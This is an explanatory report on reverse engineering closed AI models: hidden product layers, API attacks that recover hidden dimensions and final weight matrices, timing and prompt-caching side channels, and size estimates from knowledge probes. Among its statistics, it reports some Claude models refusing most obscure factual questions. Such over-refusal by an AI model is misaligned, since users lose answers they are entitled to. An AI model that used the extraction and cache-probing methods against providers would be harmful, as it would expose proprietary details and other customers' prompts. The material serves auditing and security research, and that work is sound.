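# Reverse engineering closed AI models and detecting undeclared components in AI supply chains

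## What is hidden inside a closed AI product, and who wants to know?

A closed AI model is one that outsiders can use but cannot inspect. Its developer keeps the model on its own servers or a cloud company's. Customers send text and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Reverse engineering such a model means using what outsiders can observe to infer facts the developer has not published, such as the model's size, its training data or any earlier model it was derived from. The same methods apply to products that companies build on other companies' models, where a buyer may not know which model the product uses. An undeclared component is any model, dataset, instruction, filter or behaviour in an AI product that the supplier has not disclosed.

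Closed release is common. Most notable AI models now come from industry, and API access was the most common form of release among those tracked in 2025 by Stanford University's annual AI Index, according to Help Net Security's news report on the Index, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). In its technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing both competition and the safety implications of large models (quoted in Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

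### The layers of a product

Suppose a software company sells accounting firms an AI assistant that it advertises as built in-house. When a user asks about a tax deadline, the question goes to a data centre, where a filter checks it for forbidden content. A router then decides which model will handle it, sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model. The application searches a store of tax documents for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. It places those passages and the question below a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user does not see. The model produces an answer, and a second filter checks it before the user sees it. The company may have built all of these parts itself, or it may have written only the system prompt.

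The deepest component is the base model, a trained model that a developer uses as the starting point for another. Training one from scratch is expensive, so a small company has good reason to license one or download one with public weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic record of what model developers disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release.

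Some of that fall may be due to changes in the 2025 edition, which replaced many of its indicators and added new companies. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure is also incomplete for models with downloadable weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

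Further training adjusts the base model for a task or style. Suppliers often advertise the result ("tuned for accountants") without publishing the training examples. Disclosure of system prompts varies. A developer can meet the Index's low bar by disclosing the default prompt for at least one distribution channel. A company whose product consists largely of its prompt has a commercial reason to keep it private. The Index, which scores model developers and not the companies that build on their models, has no separate indicator for retrieval. A supplier may name the kinds of documents its product searches but not the specific sources.

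Suppliers tend to describe filters in general terms, for security as well as commercial reasons. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that access to a developer's safety classifiers would expose their weaknesses, and that a leak could help attackers.

The router is an easily overlooked component that can put several models behind one product name. Mozilla notes, for example, that the published scores for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol belong to deployed systems with fallbacks, in which another model can answer instead. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists hidden routing and provider-side updates among the things that make an AI system's behaviour hard to reproduce.

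The last hidden component is the hosting provider, the company whose machines run the model. Two hosts can offer the same model under the same name but return different answers. One cause is quantization, storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. The Index calls for developers to disclose quantization for their five largest distribution channels.

### Inside the model

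A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can produce. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's at about 100,000.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and the parameter count is how many there are. In a mixture-of-experts model only some of the parameters take part in processing each token. A model of this kind might hold 100 billion parameters in total and use 10 billion of them for a given token, so an outsider who has estimated one count has not thereby found the other. (The component that selects the experts is also a router, but it sits inside the model and has no connection with the product's router.)

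Within the model, each token takes the form of a vector, a list of numbers. The length of that list is the hidden dimension. In the LLaMA family it ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final vector by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the text so far, g(p) is the final vector, of length h, and W is a matrix with l rows and h columns, where l is the size of the vocabulary. The result z holds one raw score for each possible next token, and these scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

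P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The log probability is the logarithm of P. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the log probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the log probabilities equal the gaps between the logits, but the logits' absolute values can't be recovered, because logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Some APIs return log probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned every logit.

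### Levels of access

Black-box access to a model means being able only to send it inputs and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and everything the model computes internally. The term "grey-box" has no settled meaning, so it is clearer to say what the outsider can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a limited view of a model's inner workings, including the probabilities of its outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for the access of a company that holds its own product's logs, prompts and retrieval store but not the weights of the underlying model.

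| What the outsider sees | Questions it can help to answer | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Which known model the answers resemble; whether the service has changed; whether the model can recite a given text | Exact dimensions; which layer of the product caused an answer |
| Text with log probabilities | The same questions with finer evidence; sometimes the hidden dimension | Most of the weights; the full list of training data |
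| Timing of the answers | Rough clues to the active parameter count, or to a change of model or hardware | A clean separation of the model's effect from that of server load and hardware |
| Full weights | Exact architecture and parameter count; direct comparison with other models; a search for planted behaviour | The training data; the prompt, filters and router of a hosted product |

Anyone who can query a service can usually also time its replies, but researchers treat timing as a separate source of evidence from the text. Carlini and colleagues excluded timing from their attack, which used only the content of the API's replies.

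Even with a model's full weights, an investigator cannot see everything in a product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not include the training data. The weights also don't show what the supplier has built around the model in a live product. For that, an outsider needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access: documentation, source code, data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

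The main weakness of text alone is that it does not show which layer produced it. If the accounting assistant refuses a question, the refusal may come from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor study a filter in isolation. They also found black-box methods unreliable at detecting rare failures, including backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, because the results show how the actual system behaves, which a document describing the system cannot guarantee.

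Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical incident to show how much an investigation depends on access. A financial advice firm deploys another company's assistant, which steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks. The firm can read its own logs and check whether someone has corrupted the retrieval store, but it cannot examine the model. The model's provider can check for poisoned training data. An outside regulator has little besides the harmful answers, and must query the system or build a stand-in model to test. Its conclusions are the least certain of the three, and an unannounced update by the provider could prevent anyone from repeating its tests.

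Even outside evaluators whom a developer invites in often get little more than black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current third-party evaluations. They also get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Kinds of reverse engineering

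Writers use the terms "model stealing", "extraction" and "reverse engineering" loosely. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, uses one heading for recovering training data, extracting parameters and imitating a model's abilities. These activities have different aims, and success at one seldom implies success at another.

Investigators use architecture inference to learn how a model is built, such as its hidden dimension or parameter count. They use fingerprinting to tell whether two models are the same or related, by finding a measurable pattern in a model's weights or outputs that distinguishes it from other models. Fingerprinting can succeed without revealing anything about a model's size. A structural fact is not a good fingerprint by itself, because models from different developers can share it. LLaMA 7B and Pythia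 6.9B, for example, both have a hidden dimension of 4,096. A matching dimension alone therefore cannot settle a question of provenance, such as whether a company built its model from another developer's weights, which people asked about the coding model Composer 2.

Training-data inference tries to work out what data a model was trained on. Membership inference, one form of it, uses the model's behaviour to decide whether a given text was in that data. Other methods try to make the model reproduce passages it has memorised, or estimate what share of the data was code or a particular language.

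Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, produces a new model rather than information about the original. The new model may differ in size and structure and still perform similarly on the tasks its maker cares about. Some developers accuse rivals of distilling their models on an industrial scale. In weight theft, someone obtains the original model by taking the file, through a break-in or with an insider's help, and doesn't need to deduce anything about it. People confuse weight theft with reverse engineering partly because queries can occasionally recover a fragment of the weights.

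### Who looks, and why

Buyers want to know what they are paying for and who handles their data. According to Help Net Security, an organisation that cannot see a model's architecture or training has to judge a vendor on observed performance and documentation. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, look for hidden components because each is a possible point of failure, and because knowing the underlying model helps them choose tests. Regulators and incident investigators need to assign responsibility along a chain of suppliers.

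Several groups want to know what data a model was trained on. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that without this information, rights holders cannot check whether AI companies respect their wishes, privacy watchdogs cannot tell whether sensitive records went into a model, and researchers struggle to understand what the models learned from.

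Rivals and criminals have simpler motives. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists three: avoiding query fees, recovering private training data, and learning how a spam or malware detector works in order to get past it. People with different motives can use the same techniques, and a query that helps a buyer check a supplier's claim may also help a competitor.

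### Early history

Tramèr and colleagues showed that a paying customer could copy a model through its API. Their simplest target was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input values by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. Each returned probability gave them one equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries were generally enough to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, they copied a digit-recognition model in 70 seconds with 650 queries, after training the model in their own account to stand in for a victim's. Even when the probabilities were withheld, they could match several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries.

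Oh et al. (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, tried to infer a model's design rather than copy the model. They built about 11,000 small networks that recognise handwritten digits, varying 12 attributes such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the portion of data used. They then trained a classifier on 5,000 of these networks to predict the attributes of an unseen network from its answers to 100 images. The classifier was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for chance. Its accuracy fell to 39.5% when the networks returned only their top answer instead of more detailed outputs.

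The same method identified the family of larger image classifiers in 90.4% of trials, where chance would give 20%. These predictions made attacks slightly more effective. Images altered to fool the predicted family caused errors 85.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for images aimed at several families at once. The digit experiments were unusually favourable to the method because it had thousands of comparison networks trained on the same kind of data as the target. *DREAM* (2023) later dropped the assumption that the investigator has the target's training data.

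Most of these methods do not work on language models. An outsider cannot afford to train thousands of large models for comparison. Carlini and colleagues list further obstacles to copying weights exactly. Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot make the tiny numerical adjustments that earlier attacks relied on. They also contain components that those attacks could not handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger. Carlini's team instead started at the output end and recovered the final matrix W, up to a linear transformation, from two smaller OpenAI models, ada and babbage. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, that matrix holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the parameters.

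## What does an API reveal about a model's architecture?

An API that returns a model's scores as well as its text can reveal the model's hidden dimension, h, and sometimes its final weight matrix. This is possible because the model's last step, z = W · g(p), turns a vector of h numbers into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 scores, so the scores follow a pattern that an outsider can detect.

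### Counting dimensions

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and a hidden dimension of 2. Let the five rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). Three prompts might then produce these logits:

| Prompt | Final vector (hidden) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | (4, 7) | 4 | 7 | 11 | −3 | 15 |

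An outsider who sees only the scores can see that the third row equals the first plus twice the second. The row for any further prompt would also be a mixture of the first two, because every possible final vector is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3). All the rows therefore lie in a two-dimensional plane inside a five-dimensional space. The number of independent rows in such a table is its rank, which can't exceed h no matter how many prompts the outsider sends.

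Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, measures the rank. It finds the independent directions in which the rows spread out and gives each a singular value, which is larger when the spread is wider. The toy table has singular values of about 22.5, 2.7 and 0. Two are clearly above zero, so h = 2.

On a real model, the outsider needs slightly more than h prompts, because a table with fewer than h rows doesn't reveal the limit on its rank. Models compute at limited precision, so the singular values past the true dimension are small rather than zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. Their estimates were within one of the true dimension for five of the six open models they tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but appeared to have 757 because it did not measurably use the other 11 at its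 default precision. The calculation also works on a subset of the vocabulary with more than h tokens.

APIs generally return log probabilities instead of logits, but these work just as well. For prompt 1 in the toy model, the log probabilities are −3.20, −4.20, −2.20, −4.20 and −0.20, each of which is the logit minus 5.20. The shift differs between prompts but is the same for every token within a prompt. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) removes the shift by subtracting each prompt's average. Here that gives −0.4, −1.4, 0.6, −1.4 and 2.6 from either the logits or the log probabilities.

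### The 2024 attacks

In early 2024 OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, an amount added to a token's logit to make the model use that token more or less often. An outsider could add enough to lift an unlikely token into the top five, then subtract the known amount. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered the complete row of scores.

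With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

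OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The team published the first three because OpenAI had already deprecated those models, and withheld the GPT-3.5 figures at the company's request. To protect the other three models' weights, they extracted the final matrix only from ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. Afterwards they deleted the data from the attack.

They recovered W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. More queries would not remove the ambiguity, because a developer could rotate all the model's internal vectors, rotate W to compensate, and leave every output unchanged. Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, rescale their internal vectors by one of two common methods, LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm removes one dimension, and this drop is visible in the singular values after some subtraction. The log probabilities from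 ada and babbage showed the drop, which revealed that both models use LayerNorm.

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and tested it on the version of gpt-3.5-turbo that OpenAI was serving in February 2024. Using nearly 6,000 prompts, they saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, reasoning that corrupted responses can only add spurious dimensions and that developers traditionally choose powers of two.

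The figure of 4,096 is an informed guess. The second of those reasons for it is weak, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and 4,608, a multiple of 512, falls inside the range Carlini's team measured. OpenAI's confirmation doesn't settle the matter either, since it concerned the team's unpublished numbers for other versions of GPT-3.5.

### Working under tighter restrictions

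Carlini and colleagues warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers returned a log probability only for the token the model had produced and no longer let customers bias the logits. These restrictions disable both of the 2024 attacks. Ellis and colleagues built a new attack, NightVision, to find out what the restricted APIs still reveal.

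With logit bias gone, an outsider learns a token's log probability only when the model produces that token. Sampling many prompts therefore gives a table with many missing entries, because different prompts lead to different tokens. NightVision uses prompts that many different tokens could plausibly follow, so repeated sampling produces a wide range of tokens for each prompt. It then discards the prompts and tokens with the most missing entries until every remaining prompt has a log probability for every remaining token. More than h tokens must remain.

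The singular values of this block decrease gradually, with no sharp drop at h. NightVision therefore looks for a bend in the curve and rounds its position up to a multiple of 128, because developers usually choose such dimensions.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12, while the worst errors were between 49% and 64%. Insufficient sampling may explain some of the failures. Llama 3.1 8B has a dimension of 4,096, but even with the largest budget the method searched for the bend only between 1,655 and 3,077. When the search range lies below the true dimension, the estimate is at best a lower bound.

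For mixture-of-experts models, the average error was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the pattern emerges sooner in these models because they route each token to a few experts. But none of the mixture models they list has a hidden dimension above 2,048, and they also found that smaller dimensions need less sampling. The low error may therefore be due as much to the small hidden dimensions of the models they chose as to the mixture-of-experts design.

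### Estimating depth from response times

NightVision uses the speed of a service to estimate its model's depth, or number of layers. Before a model can produce its first token it must process the entire prompt, and in a standard transformer each layer compares the prompt's tokens with one another. For long prompts, the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length:

T ≈ β · D · n² · h + α

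T is the time to the first token, D is the number of layers and n is the prompt length in tokens. The constants α and β account for fixed delays and hardware speed. Ellis and colleagues learned these constants from open models of known depth. They then timed the target model on prompts of several lengths, inserted their estimate of h and solved for D.

To get a parameter count they assumed that the target is built like LLaMA. With their default proportions, and ignoring a tiny term, the formula comes to

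P ≈ 2 · l · h + 13 · D · h²

where l is the vocabulary size. The first term covers the matrices at the input and output, and the second covers the layers. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 32 layers, and the formula gives the correct total of 8.03 billion.

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were each off by about 53% on average. With that error, a model of 8 billion parameters would be estimated at about 3.8 or 12.2 billion. Below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100% because processing the prompt no longer took up most of the response time.

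The 53% figure also depends on having an accurate value for the hidden dimension, h. When Ellis and colleagues used their own estimates of h, with a budget of about 800 billion tokens, the average errors for the larger models were about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

The formula gives a poor estimate of the total size of a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.4 billion for each token. Even given the model's true hidden dimension (2,048), depth (48) and vocabulary, the default formula gives just 3.2 billion. An investigator who did not know that the model was a mixture would put its size at about a tenth of the real figure. Methods that estimate size from how well a model answers questions about obscure facts do not require knowing its architecture.

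### From open models to closed ones

Ellis and colleagues could check their answers because they used open models, but their test conditions differed from those of a commercial service. They ran each model on a single processor and sent timing requests one at a time. A commercial provider may split a model across many processors, process requests from many customers together and move traffic between data centres. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the timing method on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving environments.

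The constants could carry over from one type of Nvidia processor to another, though errors were still around 50%. Adjusting the constants this way requires timings from other models running on the target's platform. An investigator might get these from a host that serves many open models, but there is no obvious source of reference timings when a developer serves only its own closed models.

The test also included no model with a hidden dimension above 4,096, half that of LLaMA 65B, and larger dimensions require more sampling. The timing formula also fails for some newer designs. The Qwen 3.5 models replace some of their attention layers with a type whose computation does not grow with the square of the prompt's length, so the formula needed separate constants for them. An investigator would not know in advance whether a closed model had such layers. The margin of error of a NightVision estimate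 for a commercial model would therefore be unknown, and it cannot be inferred from the averages for the open models.

### What caching gives away

Response times can also reveal design facts unrelated to size. Many providers use prompt caching, storing the intermediate results from one prompt and reusing them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so that the later response starts sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 by comparing response times for prompts they had repeated with times for new random ones. They counted caching as detected only if the difference was so large that chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

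They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, at least one model's cache was shared among all customers, so one customer could in principle learn whether another had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. They couldn't reconstruct other people's prompts in practice, because a single wrong token prevents a match. They reported their findings to the providers, and at least five made changes.

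The same test showed that text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors for uses such as search, is a decoder-only transformer, assuming it is a transformer at all. OpenAI had not published this. Responses came faster when a prompt had the same beginning as an earlier one, even if the endings differed. Gu and colleagues confirmed that changing the ending changed the returned vector, so OpenAI must have been reusing stored results for the shared beginning rather than returning a stored answer. Such reuse is possible only if each token's internal results don't depend on later tokens, as in a decoder-only transformer. In an encoder, the other common design for embedding models, they do depend on later tokens, so a new ending would make the stored results useless.

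This inference is narrower than a NightVision estimate but much more reliable, because the outsider only needs to detect whether an effect exists. Failing to detect caching, however, is weak evidence that a provider doesn't use it. DeepSeek's API reported when a prompt had hit its cache, yet Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times.

### API restrictions and their costs

Together, these methods recover very little of a model. The final matrix of LLaMA 65B holds 32,000 × 8,192 numbers, about 0.4% of the model's parameters, compared with 2% for LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past that one layer, and no immediate practical use for it. NightVision estimates three numbers and recovers no weights. Its estimates might help a rival guess at a developer's costs but would not let the rival run the model.

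The restrictions have made even a rough estimate of the hidden dimension much more expensive. To get within 30% of the true value, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as a logit-bias version of the Carlini attack. The median budget was around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 to $100,000 at the 5 to 25 cents per million prompt tokens that Gu and colleagues paid for small chat models in 2024. Finding ada's exact dimension had cost $1. A well-funded competitor could afford the higher price more easily than an academic auditor.

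Providers could have hidden log probabilities while keeping logit bias, but Carlini and colleagues could still work out the logits by adjusting the bias until the model's top choice changed. The most precise version of this method took about 15 times as many queries. Adding noise to the scores would weaken the attack but could make the API less useful. A provider could also make a model appear wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small by padding its final layer with small random components, so that its 768 dimensions looked like 1,024. A clean drop in the singular values can therefore mislead an investigator if the provider has reason to disguise the model.

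The leak between customers through prompt caching is simpler to stop. A provider can keep a separate cache for each user, which should preserve most of the gain in speed, according to Gu and colleagues. Users could still learn about the model's design from their own cached prompts. To prevent that too, the provider would have to turn caching off or delay the faster responses, and customers would lose the gain in speed.

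Removing logit bias took away a tool that ordinary customers used to block unwanted words or force output into a fixed format. Auditors also lost a way to monitor a service, because, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, the subspace in which a model's scores lie acts as a signature. In their test on Pythia 70M, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout training, a set of scores fitted the subspace of the copy that produced it but not those of the copies saved just before and after.

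An auditor who could collect full rows of scores could distinguish between kinds of change. If the scores for a prompt changed but the subspace did not, the provider had probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace also changed, the final layer was different. Related tests can help identify which model a service is running.

For this reason Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of access outweighed the harm to providers, and saw no need to change the APIs. As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggested that APIs offer both log probabilities and logit bias but refuse requests that use both. They estimated that this would make the attack ten times as expensive. An auditor would also have to pay ten times as much to collect full rows of scores, but could still read the log probabilities of the most likely tokens at the normal price.

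## How can the size of a closed model be estimated?

NightVision gives a parameter count only if the investigator makes assumptions about how the model is built. An outsider can also estimate a model's size from its answers to questions about obscure facts, how well it has memorised famous texts, or what it seems to cost to run. None of these methods needs log probabilities.

### What a model knows

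A model can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it has to store a fact like the year a provincial museum opened because it can't work it out. Picking one year out of about 500 takes 9 bits of information. In earlier experiments, language models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so each such fact takes up between two and five parameters. Better training can help a small model reason like a larger one, but the small model still needs parameters to store facts.

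*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) turned this idea into a test of model size. It is a single-author preprint from Pine AI, which makes an AI assistant, and a coding agent did most of the experiments and writing under Li's direction.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li sorted them using six models of increasing size. For example, a third-tier question is one that the third model answers correctly and the second does not. One easy question is about the capital of Norway. None of the six models could answer the questions in the top tier, such as which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). About 900 questions come from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer science researchers. Li later dropped 89 flawed questions, mostly ones with ambiguous names. A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers, so the obscure tiers count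 as much as the easy ones.

The storage limit alone would say almost nothing about size, since 1,400 facts of 9 bits each would fit in about 6,300 parameters. Li instead treats the questions as a sample of everything a model knows, and calibrates the sample on 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The fitted line is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀(N)

where N is the parameter count in billions. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in these models' scores (R² = 0.910).

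Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning mode on, scored 75.1%. (0.751 − 0.242) / 0.159 is about 3.2, and 10^3.2 is about 1,600, so the estimate is 1,600 billion, or 1.6 trillion, parameters. To measure the method's error, Li predicted the size of each open model from a line fitted to the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of predictions within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which for Opus 4.6 means 503 billion to 5.1 trillion parameters.

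| Model | Developer | Score | 90% interval for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 82.6% | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 80.5% | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 79.5% | 943 billion to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 77.2% | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 76.6% | 619 billion to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | Anthropic | 75.1% | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
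| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 72.3% | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 71.0% | 277 billion to 2.8 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.9% | 74 to 753 billion |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. One percentage point changes the estimate by about 16%. Above one trillion parameters, the line is based on only two open models, so the figures in the upper half of the table are largely extrapolation. Li also excluded open models from the calibration if they refused excessively or if later training had degraded them, and an outsider may not know whether a closed model has either problem.

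Some estimates for open models are far from the true size. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its scores imply 2.2 trillion with reasoning on and 181 billion with reasoning off, although the weights are the same.

### Refusals and guesses

Claude Opus 4.8 is at the bottom of the table because it often declines to answer, and a refusal scores zero. Without reasoning, the estimate for successive Opus models falls from 1.3 trillion parameters (4.6) to 538 billion (4.7) and 236 billion (4.8). Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals rather than to smaller models. Results from two earlier Anthropic models support this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of fifth-tier questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Based on their overall scores of 72.6% and 51.1%, the size estimate for the newer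 model would be about 22 times smaller.

Li therefore calls the estimates for cautious models lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if nothing else raises the score, and the result for DeepSeek V4 Flash shows that something else can raise it.

Subtracting points for wrong answers would reduce the disadvantage of refusing instead of guessing, but it changes the estimates unevenly. GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses when it can't answer correctly. With no penalty, Li's estimates are 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, both are about 1.2 trillion. The line fits the open models slightly better with the penalty, so the calibration gives no strong reason to prefer Li's scoring rule. The published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

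### Criticism of the first version

The first version of the preprint estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely on social media. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reproduced the results from Li's code and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which could take a model's score in a hard tier below zero. Li wrote that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more. The calibration line therefore became flatter, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

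The critics also flagged 131 questions, mostly in the hard tiers, as ambiguous or wrong. Some were about researchers who share a name with others in the field.

With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC took the size of this change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to its authors' choices, and did not offer the new estimate as the true size. Li agreed, replying that "it cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models", and said that the project had taken about four days with no outside review. The table above comes from the revised version, which drops the penalty and the flawed questions and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion.

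Every check the critics ran upheld one of the original findings, that among open models of the same size, newer ones answer questions about obscure facts no better than older ones. Ordinary benchmarks fail as measures of size because their scores do rise with newer models of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month, so a high score may only mean that a model is recent.

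### Mixtures, training data and retrieval

In a mixture-of-experts model, facts can be stored in any of the experts, including those that a given token does not use, so total parameters should predict knowledge better than active ones. Among the 41 mixtures in the calibration, total size explains 67% of the variation in scores and active size 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that these figures exaggerate the gap, because most of the mixtures have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range is bound to explain little. Total size is still the better guess at what the probes measure. In the first version's data, the median error was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active parameters.

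Differences in training data are harder to deal with. A model can store only facts it has read, and it usually needs to have read them many times. Among the computer scientists in the question set, citation measures explain only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognise them. Li found that models recognise the makers of widely used tools more often, because tutorials and documentation repeat their names. A model trained on more of that kind of text will look larger than it is, and one whose developer decided that obscure facts weren't worth the training time will look smaller. An outsider can't tell either case from a real difference in size. The questions are also public, so future models may train on them, though Li says anyone can generate a new set in a few hours.

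A service that looks up answers could score well whatever the size of its model. Li argues that the tested services did not do this, because no model got more than about 28% of the top tier right, and a search engine should find many of those answers easily. This is good evidence that the APIs Li tested don't routinely search for answers, but it doesn't cover a finished product with its own retrieval store. To estimate the size of the model in such a product, an investigator would have to turn retrieval off or find questions that the store can't answer.

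### Memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on well-known texts rather than obscure facts. These texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, appear many times in the training data of almost every large model, and larger models memorise them more accurately. Nikolić took fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 such texts and measured how often each model gave the correct next word. Four little-known recent texts served as a baseline for general prediction skill.

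This produces 444 accuracy figures per model. A standard technique, principal component analysis, combines them into the single index z that best separates the models from one another. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 open models of between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

size in billions = 41.18 · e^(0.62z)

All 19 are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. This is a better result than Li's, but it covers far fewer models, none above 405 billion parameters.

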